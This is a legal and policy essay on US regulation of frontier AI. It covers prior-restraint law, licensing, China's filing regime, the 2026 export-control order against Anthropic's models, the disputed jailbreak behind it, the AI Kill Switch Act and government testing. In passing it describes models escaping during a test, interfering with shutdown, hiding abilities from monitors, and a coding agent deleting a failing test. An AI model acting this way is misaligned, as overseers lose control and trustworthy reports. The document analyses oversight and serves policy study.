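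Federal review is currently voluntary, at least formally. An executive order of June 2026 created a 30-day review window but no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The government nonetheless used export controls against two Anthropic models the same month. In December, the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines under a nonbinding accord. One gives the companies until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

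### Prior restraint

American suspicion of licensing speech goes back to the English rules that required printers to get official approval before publishing. Someone punished after publication has at least reached an audience, and a court can examine what they said, but if a censor blocks a text in advance, the public never learns what it said. Courts distinguish two forms of prior restraint. The classic form is a direct ban on publishing something, usually by court order, and the other is an administrative licensing scheme, which courts tolerate more readily.

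The leading case on the classic form of prior restraint is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A state law let judges shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers as public nuisances. Officials used it against Jay Near, whose Minneapolis paper had accused them of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court struck down the law 5–4 and described preventing prior restraints as the chief purpose of press freedom. It allowed for exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

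Forty years later the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. It lost six to three, so classification alone was not enough to justify blocking publication. Lawyers usually quote the test from Justice Stewart's concurrence, which allows the government to block publication only if it will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its ..."

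The government did win once in a trial court, in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and a federal judge in Wisconsin forbade it. He reasoned that free speech would not survive a nuclear war. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same material, so no higher court ruled on the order. Supporters of AI restrictions can cite the decision, but it binds no other court, and the case also shows how easily secret information can become public during litigation.

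The rules for licensing schemes come largely from film censorship cases. Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore exhibitor, was convicted of showing a film without submitting it to Maryland's censors, who conceded that they would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the state's procedure was defective. The Court held that a censor must quickly either approve a film or go to court, must prove that the film is unprotected speech, and must leave the final decision to a judge, who must also act promptly.

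In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), an Ohio city had let its mayor grant or refuse permits for newspaper vending boxes on whatever terms he thought necessary and reasonable. The Court held that a newspaper could challenge the ordinance without applying for a permit, because a publisher who needs the mayor's goodwill may soften its coverage of him, and no court would see that happen. It added that general rules such as building permits seldom work as censorship. A license to train a model looks more like a building permit than a release license does, because an agency grants it before the model has produced anything.

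In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), organizers of rallies for legal marijuana challenged a rule requiring permits for park gatherings of more than fifty people. The Court unanimously upheld the rule. Because the permit requirement did not depend on what anyone planned to say, the city did not need the Freedman procedures. Mark and Scher take this to mean that content-neutral schemes need no procedural safeguards, which goes a little too far. The Court still required standards clear enough to guide officials and to let a judge review their decisions.

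An AI license could fall on either side. Testing whether a model tries to escape its developer's control resembles counting people in a park, because it concerns what the system does. Testing whether the model explains how to culture a pathogen looks more like reviewing a film. Mark and Scher expect an approval regime to include both kinds of test, and accept that a court might apply strict scrutiny to the second. They also warn that government-required safety training might change what a model says about harmless subjects, since researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. A court would more likely treat such a change as a side effect than as censorship, provided the agency had not intended it.

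If courts decide that weights and outputs are not speech, much of this would no longer apply. Mark and Scher cite *CFTC v. Vartuli*, a 2000 Second Circuit decision that upheld a registration requirement for sellers of automated trading software. A legislature that followed Vagle's advice would still include the safeguards.

### Licensing a model and classifying research

Some proposals would go beyond licensing the release of products and classify dangerous AI research, which would stop researchers from publishing ideas such as a more efficient way to train models. Mark and Scher model this classification on the Atomic Energy Act, under which some nuclear information is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone produces it, even outside government.

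Secrecy of this kind has worked before. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues withheld results showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists rejected graphite after a faulty measurement and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained enough of. But Szilard's group withheld its results voluntarily, so no court had to approve the secrecy.

Mark and Scher find compulsory classification much harder to defend than licensing. Academic papers and algorithms are probably speech, and an order not to publish them would be a classic prior restraint, subject to something like Justice Stewart's test. Classifying information also doesn't by itself prevent anyone from publishing it. The government must either seek an order before publication or prosecute afterwards, and a trial may expose more of the secret, which is one reason officials often handle leaks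 through internal discipline.

The evidence would also be thin. The government could describe exactly what a hydrogen bomb does, but when Mark and Scher wrote in 2025, they knew of no demonstrated destruction by AI. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives the government more evidence, but its consequences were limited, and a paper on training methods is many steps away from any attack. Licensing requires less evidence. Even under strict scrutiny, the government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the 2010 decision on material support for terrorist groups, in which the Supreme Court did not require proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher think the argument would work better for biological weapons than for loss of control, which some judges may find too abstract.

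### A license application, with and without its safeguards

Suppose Congress requires a license before anyone offers the public a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the licensing agency's published standard, the model must not give testers working help on a fixed set of weapons tasks while its safeguards are on, and the company must protect the weights to a stated level of security. The agency has 45 days to decide. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and go to court within a week to defend them, and the court must rule within 30 days.

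For example, a developer applies for a license on March 1. Testers get past the model's safeguards on three tasks involving pathogens. The agency refuses the license on April 10, putting the details in a sealed annex, and files in court on April 15. The developer replies that the model only repeated a published textbook. A judge with security clearance to read the annex compares the transcripts with the textbook and by May 15 either upholds the refusal or orders the agency to issue the license. Meanwhile, the developer could fix the safeguards and apply again.

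If the law had no published standard and let the agency refuse any model that is not "in the public interest," the agency would have the same power as the mayor in *Lakewood*. An official could turn down a company because its model's answers were rude about the president, and nobody could prove that this was the reason. Knowing this, companies might train their models to give polite answers about the president without being asked.

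Without the deadline, the agency could leave an application pending until the model was obsolete, and the developer would have no refusal to appeal. A court would object for the reason given in *Freedman*, that delay can suppress speech as completely as a ban. Legislators would also have to decide what happens if the agency misses the deadline. Under FDA rules, a company may begin human trials of a drug thirty days after filing unless the agency objects. A similar default would satisfy a court more easily, but it would let a developer release a dangerous model whenever the agency fell behind. Letting the agency ask a judge for a short extension would be safer.

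If Congress removed prompt court review, the developer could still sue, but an ordinary lawsuit can take years, and the model would be worthless by the end. The agency's decision would in practice be final, which was the defect in Maryland's film law.

The burden of proof is the hardest safeguard to fit into a safety regime. *Freedman* puts it on the censor, while drug law makes the company prove that its product works and is safe, and a safety case likewise puts the burden on the developer. The lead opinion in *FW/PBS v. Dallas*, a 1990 case about licenses for adult businesses, relaxed the *Freedman* rule because the city was judging applicants and not particular books or films. An agency that reads a model's answers about pathogens is closer to judging the films. A statute could probably satisfy *Freedman* by requiring the developer to produce the evidence and the agency to persuade the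 judge, so that officials would not have to test the model from scratch.

Even with good procedure, the weapons tasks must survive strict scrutiny if the court treats them as a content rule. That is a reason to keep the list of tasks short and to exclude publicly available information, as SB 53 does.

### Policy objections

Mark and Scher favor approval regulation but concede that administrative procedure may be too slow for it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, for example, would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call the act's biggest problem. Frequent model updates would add to the delays if each one needed a license. An agency could accept notice for many updates and review only those that raise a model's measured capabilities or weaken its safeguards. It would still have to compete with the companies it licenses to hire people who can tell which updates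 need review.

Licensing also tends to favor companies that can afford lawyers and testers. Ball warned that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Spending tiers like those in the FRONTIER Act mostly solve this problem, because a company that has spent billions on development can pay for an application. They help less when a university or nonprofit wants to publish weights, because it has no sales to recover the cost from.

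Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is a more serious worry. Under the Anthropic draft, AI companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who wants next year's contract may still feel pressure to please the company. Neely gives the company some credit for proposing a test that courts can enforce, but warns that regulated companies tend to choose standards they can meet. Groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute made a similar point in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), which asked that the government, not the companies, set binding standards.

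Putting government employees in charge of the tests also creates a risk that the White House could influence the results to reward friendly companies and punish critics. In November, PBS News published an Associated Press story, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which said that officials at the Commerce Department's testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Published reasons and quick court review offer some protection against both kinds of capture, but judges can only examine refusals that someone challenges, and nobody is likely to sue over a license that the agency should have refused.

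A licensing regime also depends on reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, found that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and audits relied on methods that do not yet exist. This is a reason against a law that treats a passed test as proof of safety. It is less of a problem for conditions on weight security or network isolation, which inspectors can already check, so an agency could begin with those.

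Licensing is hardest to defend against the objection that it would not reach foreign open models. An American licensing requirement would not bind a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, and Americans could download them. Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host unlicensed models, but it could not easily control copies on private machines. Licensing would still help where the most capable models are American and closed, because it would delay the wide availability of the most dangerous abilities. The value of that delay depends on how far behind the foreign open models are and on whether defenders use the time. Mark and Scher suggest that licensing would also strengthen American competitiveness by keeping valuable technology from rivals, but this is harder to accept if those rivals can build similar models themselves.

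### China's filing system

China already screens public AI services, and approval depends partly on content. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Regulators test the models and can delay a launch, so in practice the filing requirement works much like a license.

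A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks that companies should check for, starting with violations of "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights. A company keeps a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those sampled. A second bank holds questions that the model should normally answer, including some about China's political system and history, and there it may refuse no more than 5 percent. Mark and Scher give an example of the effect. When users asked the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to criticize the Communist Party or discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, it asked to talk about something else.

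An American agency could use the same procedure, with a bank of questions about pathogens and a required refusal rate. The First Amendment would allow this only if the questions stayed close to mass-casualty weapons and the agency could justify each category. It would not allow a bank of questions about the government, even if a court promptly reviewed the results. The Chinese measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so a research model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack would not have needed approval.

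## Ordering a model withdrawn: export controls and emergency powers

People may not discover what a model can do until after its release, so even a careful licensing agency would sometimes approve a model it later wanted withdrawn. No American statute clearly gives the government the power to order a withdrawal. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law instead, and for more than two weeks the public had no access to one of the world's most capable models.

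### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend software against attack. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick also threatened criminal penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

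The order did not cover American users, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let approved organizations use Mythos again. The list of these organizations included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Foreign employees of the listed organizations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable remained under the original order, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30,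 according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing. HSF Kramer adds that the company changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' nationality. If the government issued a similar order, Anthropic might then be able to cut off only foreign nationals.

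### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides agree that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards), but they disagree about how dangerous it was.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it could help make a cyber weapon work. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the department's own evaluation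 of the risk. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House beforehand, S&P Global (2026) reported.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It wrote that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese line of open-weight models. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. The company then trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

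Anthropic's account is more detailed, and outsiders could check much of it by running the same tests on rival models, but the company had a lot of money at stake. The two accounts are partly compatible. The flaws in the report may have been trivial, but the bypass still showed that the safeguards could fail, and they protected a model that Anthropic itself considered better at hacking than all but the most skilled people. The decision to withdraw a model should then depend on how much a jailbreak unlocks, and nobody had found one that opened up a wide range of Fable's hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to withdraw a model, no developer could release anything, since every safeguard in the industry has such gaps. This seems right, and it suggests that a withdrawal law needs a standard for severity. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks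 on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work an attacker must do, and how easily others can find the technique.

### The legal basis

The Export Administration Regulations govern what Americans may send abroad. Usually BIS publishes a list of controlled items and exporters look up their products. BIS can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells it that a particular export now needs a license. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. BIS has used such letters to stop Nvidia from selling certain chips to China. Kessler testified that these letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a license application involves, and that no interagency review took place in this case.

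Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- 15 C.F.R. 744.22 lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

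Neither provision fits the order well. Lutnick warned that the models might reach Chinese or Russian military intelligence, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that worry a factual basis. But the regulation concerns particular countries, while the order also applied to people from elsewhere, such as a Canadian accountant. Mayer Brown calls that reach unprecedented. The second provision sets out a process of interagency review and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, why he thought he could skip it.

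Lutnick's letter did not use entry 4E091 on the control list, which covered model weights, though some commentary on the case mentions it. The entry came from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, noted in June that 4E091 was not being enforced. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November.

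### Is using a model an export?

Fable's users send it questions and receive answers, but the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. It is therefore doubtful that anything has been exported, even when the user is in another country.

To cover foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the idea of a deemed export. If an engineer from India reads controlled technical plans in Texas, the regulations treat this as an export to India, because someone has released the technology to her. This works reasonably well for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle weights, but much less well for customers, because they never see the model's weights, source code or design.

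BIS's own earlier positions count against the order. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it did not treat the remote use of cloud software as an export, provided that the user received no underlying technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote about them in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The House also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring remote access to controlled technology under export law, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power. This evidence is fairly weak, since Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency already has. But BIS itself took a more cautious route in November, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*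 (2026). It dealt with Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers by requiring licenses for the chips sent there, and did not treat renting computing power as an export in itself.

The department's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. If access lets a foreign company copy much of a model's ability, the government can argue that access transfers technology. *Harvard Law Review* answers that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. Distillation seems more serious, since laboratories already do it on a large scale, but it would justify limiting bulk use and hardly banning ordinary customers.

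Rozenshtein suggests that the department could treat the models' answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. A working exploit might qualify, and the models plainly release their answers to users. But Lutnick's letter named the two models, not a category of answers. Most answers have nothing to do with hacking, so this theory supports a total ban only if the safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was in dispute.

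BIS could have acted on a firmer legal basis. Mayer Brown points out that it could publish an entry in 0Y521, a holding category of the control list, setting technical thresholds for every developer. This would have taken longer, but other companies would have known which rules applied to them.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not sue, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. Legion, an American legal-software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute.

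Legion also argued that the models were "informational materials." The phrase comes from the Berman Amendment, which limits the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most American sanctions. Congress passed the amendment to keep presidents from using sanctions to stop books, films and similar works from crossing borders. According to *Harvard Law Review*, Fable and its answers arguably qualify.

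Even if they do, the Berman Amendment limits only IEEPA, and Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act. The export regulations have their own exemption for published software and information. According to *Harvard Law Review*, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed it because so many people used Fable. But the company had sold access to the model without publishing it, so a court might well have rejected the claim. The informational-materials argument would matter more if a future administration cut off a model through sanctions.

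No judge ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said every company building on American AI would face the same threat until policymakers set clear rules.

The government could probably have ended the case anyway. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), which concerned federal export controls on 3D-printed gun files, it argued that the claims were moot because the agency no longer controlled the files. Courts make an exception to mootness for disputes that are likely to recur but end too quickly for a judge to decide them. Legion could have pointed out that Lutnick had reserved the right to change his mind. It would still have faced a statute that exempts most export-control decisions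 from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. Courts may therefore never fully hear a challenge to a short-lived order under export law.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it bad news and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8, the administration cleared a broad release.

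Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can use it. The June executive order on AI states that it authorizes no mandatory licensing, but the Center points out that Anthropic received its letter ten days after the order. Kessler encouraged this reading when a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, replying that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. Officials reportedly completed a framework for voluntary reviews in early August but still had not published it in October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

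The claim is largely right about the practical effect on the leading American laboratories. It is harder to tell how far fear drove OpenAI, because the company presented the limited launch as a temporary step and the fastest route to wider availability. OpenAI could legally have refused. But the arrangement lacks most of what makes licensing tolerable, because a company has no published standard to meet and no formal refusal to challenge in court. The Center imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but nothing in the arrangement would reveal it.

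Courts can review informal pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court struck down a Rhode Island system in which a commission sent booksellers notices about objectionable books and mentioned possible prosecution. The notices had no legal force, but the Court found that booksellers reasonably treated them as orders. A developer could make a similar argument if it showed that officials had threatened it and a court accepted that releasing a model is speech.

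### Emergency powers written in advance

Anthropic and the Center both accept that the government should be able to stop an unsafe model under a proper statute. The AI Kill Switch Act is an attempt at one. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the June letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, days after news of the Hugging Face attack, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists it as still in committee.

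The proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training computation would cost more than $100 million. They would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model, cut off particular users or shut it down entirely. The secretary of homeland security could order such steps after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. In a covered incident, outside structured testing, a model interferes with a lawful shutdown, hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, or behaves in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. The response would have to be proportionate to the incident and could be as mild as suspending one account.

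The company would have to preserve the weights, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

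The bill would have been little help in either of the summer's emergencies. The Fable jailbreak was not a covered incident, because nobody had reported any harm from it and the model had not escaped anyone's control. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test, and the bill exempts testing. The secretary could argue that the exemption ended once the models broke out, because the bill's main example of such testing is red-teaming in a controlled environment. But one of the models involved was for internal use only, and the bill's definition of a covered company assumes that outsiders can use the model in question. The bill's trigger is also too broad in places. A coding agent that quietly deletes a failing test is arguably pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend, and only the proportionality rule would protect the developer from a drastic response.

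In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act already allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026 (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*). Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the company, and if the company offers adequate fixes, the Commission can make those binding instead. Article 93 requires a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk before the Commission requests safety measures, but does not repeat that condition for withdrawal.

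| Power | Trigger | Standard | Duration | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce order of June 12 | Department's view that the models could be diverted | Unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Until the department withdraws it | No special procedure |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Action proportionate to the incident | No end date | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days |
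| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Commission's view that a measure is needed | Necessary and appropriate | No end date | EU courts, within two months; the measure stays in force unless a judge suspends it |

The blocking power in the SAFE AI Act draft would not require an incident, but the draft's 18-month delay would probably make the power useless in an emergency during that period.

None of the powers in the table expires automatically. The temporary restraining order used in American courts is a better model. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it. An emergency AI order on those terms would have forced the department to present its evidence on Fable by June 26.

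### A withdrawal order under the First Amendment

If a model's answers are speech, a withdrawal order stops speech before it happens, as the order in *Near* did. Withdrawal also takes away a model that people already use, so they could show their loss more easily than if an agency had refused to license a new one.

The government might reply with *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookstore because prostitution took place there. The closure had nothing to do with the books, so the Court did not apply the *O'Brien* test. An order to switch off a model that had escaped its developer and was breaking into other companies' networks would be fairly similar, because it would stop harmful conduct and users would lose their conversations as a side effect.

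The order against Fable is harder to defend on that ground, because officials feared what the model would tell its users. An explanation of a software flaw is information, even if code that exploits the flaw is mainly functional. If a court still treated the order as content-neutral, *TikTok* would help the government. The Court accepted that the law left other companies with similar data practices alone, which weakens Anthropic's complaint about rival models with the same abilities. But in *TikTok* the Court was deferring to Congress, which had passed a public statute and given ByteDance 270 days to comply. The order against Fable deserves less deference because it was a private letter with a 90-minute deadline.

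The order would probably fail strict scrutiny, because a better filter was a narrower remedy. Nobody could be sure on June 12 that Anthropic would build one so quickly, so a suspension of a few days might be defensible even though an indefinite one is not. The order also required a license without setting a deadline for decisions or providing prompt court review, much like the encryption rules that the *Bernstein* panel rejected. EFF argues that export controls are especially suspect when officials impose them without clear and fair standards. Anthropic might also have claimed retaliation, given its dispute with the Pentagon. A judge ruled in August that the Pentagon's separate blacklisting of the company was illegal, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

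The government's most promising defense may be that it restricted only foreign nationals. Foreigners living abroad have no First Amendment rights, and Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals. The defense is incomplete because foreigners living in the United States generally do have free-speech rights, and officials could easily have foreseen that the restriction would cut off everyone. The defense would be stronger in a future case if Anthropic could verify its users' nationality.

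### When the weights are public

Anthropic could obey within hours because it controlled every copy of the models that the public used. A company that has published its model's weights does not control the copies people have downloaded. The Kill Switch Act does little about this, since it covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar. Export law has a similar gap because it exempts most published software. Reddie observes that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions, partly because nobody can contain them after publication.

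The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised that customers anywhere could download and run it. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the release as a response to the order. The order may have affected the timing and the advertising, but Z.ai must have trained the model well before then. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that in late 2024, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, and that in 2026 they accounted for about 61 percent of usage among its top models. OpenRouter's customers compare and switch models more than most, so the share across the whole market is probably lower.

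Withdrawing a closed model, like licensing one, delays wide access to its abilities only until open models catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated on December 3 that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI (2026) put the gap for cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If those gaps hold, an order against a closed model with a new hacking ability would delay wide access to that ability by about half a year. Defenders could use the time to repair vulnerable software, but only if they kept access to the model, as the approved organizations did with Mythos after June 26.

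If Anthropic's tests were right, the order against Fable gained less time than that, because Kimi K2.7 could already find the flaws in Amazon's report. Attackers therefore had a substitute for that task throughout the shutdown, while many defenders lost the better tool. A government that wants to prevent the release of a dangerous open-weight model has to act before the developer publishes the weights.

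## Testing before deployment

Testing is the main way a government can learn that a model is dangerous before the developer releases it. American law so far lets developers choose their own tests. Several proposals in Congress would change this, and the European Union already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them.

### How a test works

A testing law must specify what access testers get. With an ordinary customer account, they can measure only what customers would experience. If the developer switches the safeguards off, they can measure what the model can do, which is roughly what a thief with stolen weights would get. Britain's AI Security Institute had this kind of access for its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Testers who can also read internal records and interview staff can check the company's security and monitoring.

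Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, which specialists call elicitation. A model that fails a hacking task in a chat window may succeed if it can run code, read the error messages and keep trying for hours. Testers therefore connect the model to tools and repeat each task, since a single failure could be bad luck. Early cyber tests used puzzles from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players search for hidden text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and rarely included defenders watching the network. The institute now builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines.

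Other testers switch the safeguards back on and try to get past them, for example by disguising a harmful request as routine security work. A regulator needs both capability tests, which show how much damage a model could do if its safeguards failed, and safeguard tests, which show how hard those safeguards are to defeat. The institute's evaluation of GPT-5.5 included both, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

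Someone must also decide what result counts as dangerous. A law could set a fixed score, such as completing a simulated attack in one run out of ten. A fixed score is easy to enforce but goes out of date quickly. The law could instead treat a model as dangerous if novices who use it plan a laboratory procedure much better than novices with only a search engine. This test measures the danger more directly, but it requires volunteers and takes time.

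Finally, the law must specify who receives the report and what they can do about it. It might let a regulator require the company to strengthen a filter or delay the release. If nobody has that power, the company can release the model even after an alarming report.

### Four ways to organize testing

The cheapest option is for companies to test their own models. A company knows its model best and can examine it without anyone's permission, but it also sets its own pass mark and loses money every week that release is delayed.

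A government can instead accredit private evaluators and require companies to hire one. This brings in outside judgement without a large new agency, although the evaluators depend on the companies for fees.

In government testing, officials run the tests themselves. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make developers above a compute threshold submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Fines would start at $1 million a day, and the department would have 90 days to set up the program, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025). The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so its staff could test for weapons knowledge that no private firm may lawfully hold. Like licensing, government testing carries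 a risk of political interference.

The fourth design lets an authority order corrections based on test results, whoever runs the tests. This power is narrower than a power to refuse release, because the authority has to identify a defect and a remedy. The company also gets a clearer idea of what it must do to satisfy the authority.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed this order on June 2, 2026. Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director makes that determination.

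The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early. Government access lasts up to 30 days and comes before the partners receive the model, so it may end well before the public release. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

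Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits only Section 3, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The export-control order against Fable was therefore consistent with the text, though hardly with its spirit. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the framework as voluntary "with mandatory implications."

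The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model would not become a covered model just because it could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

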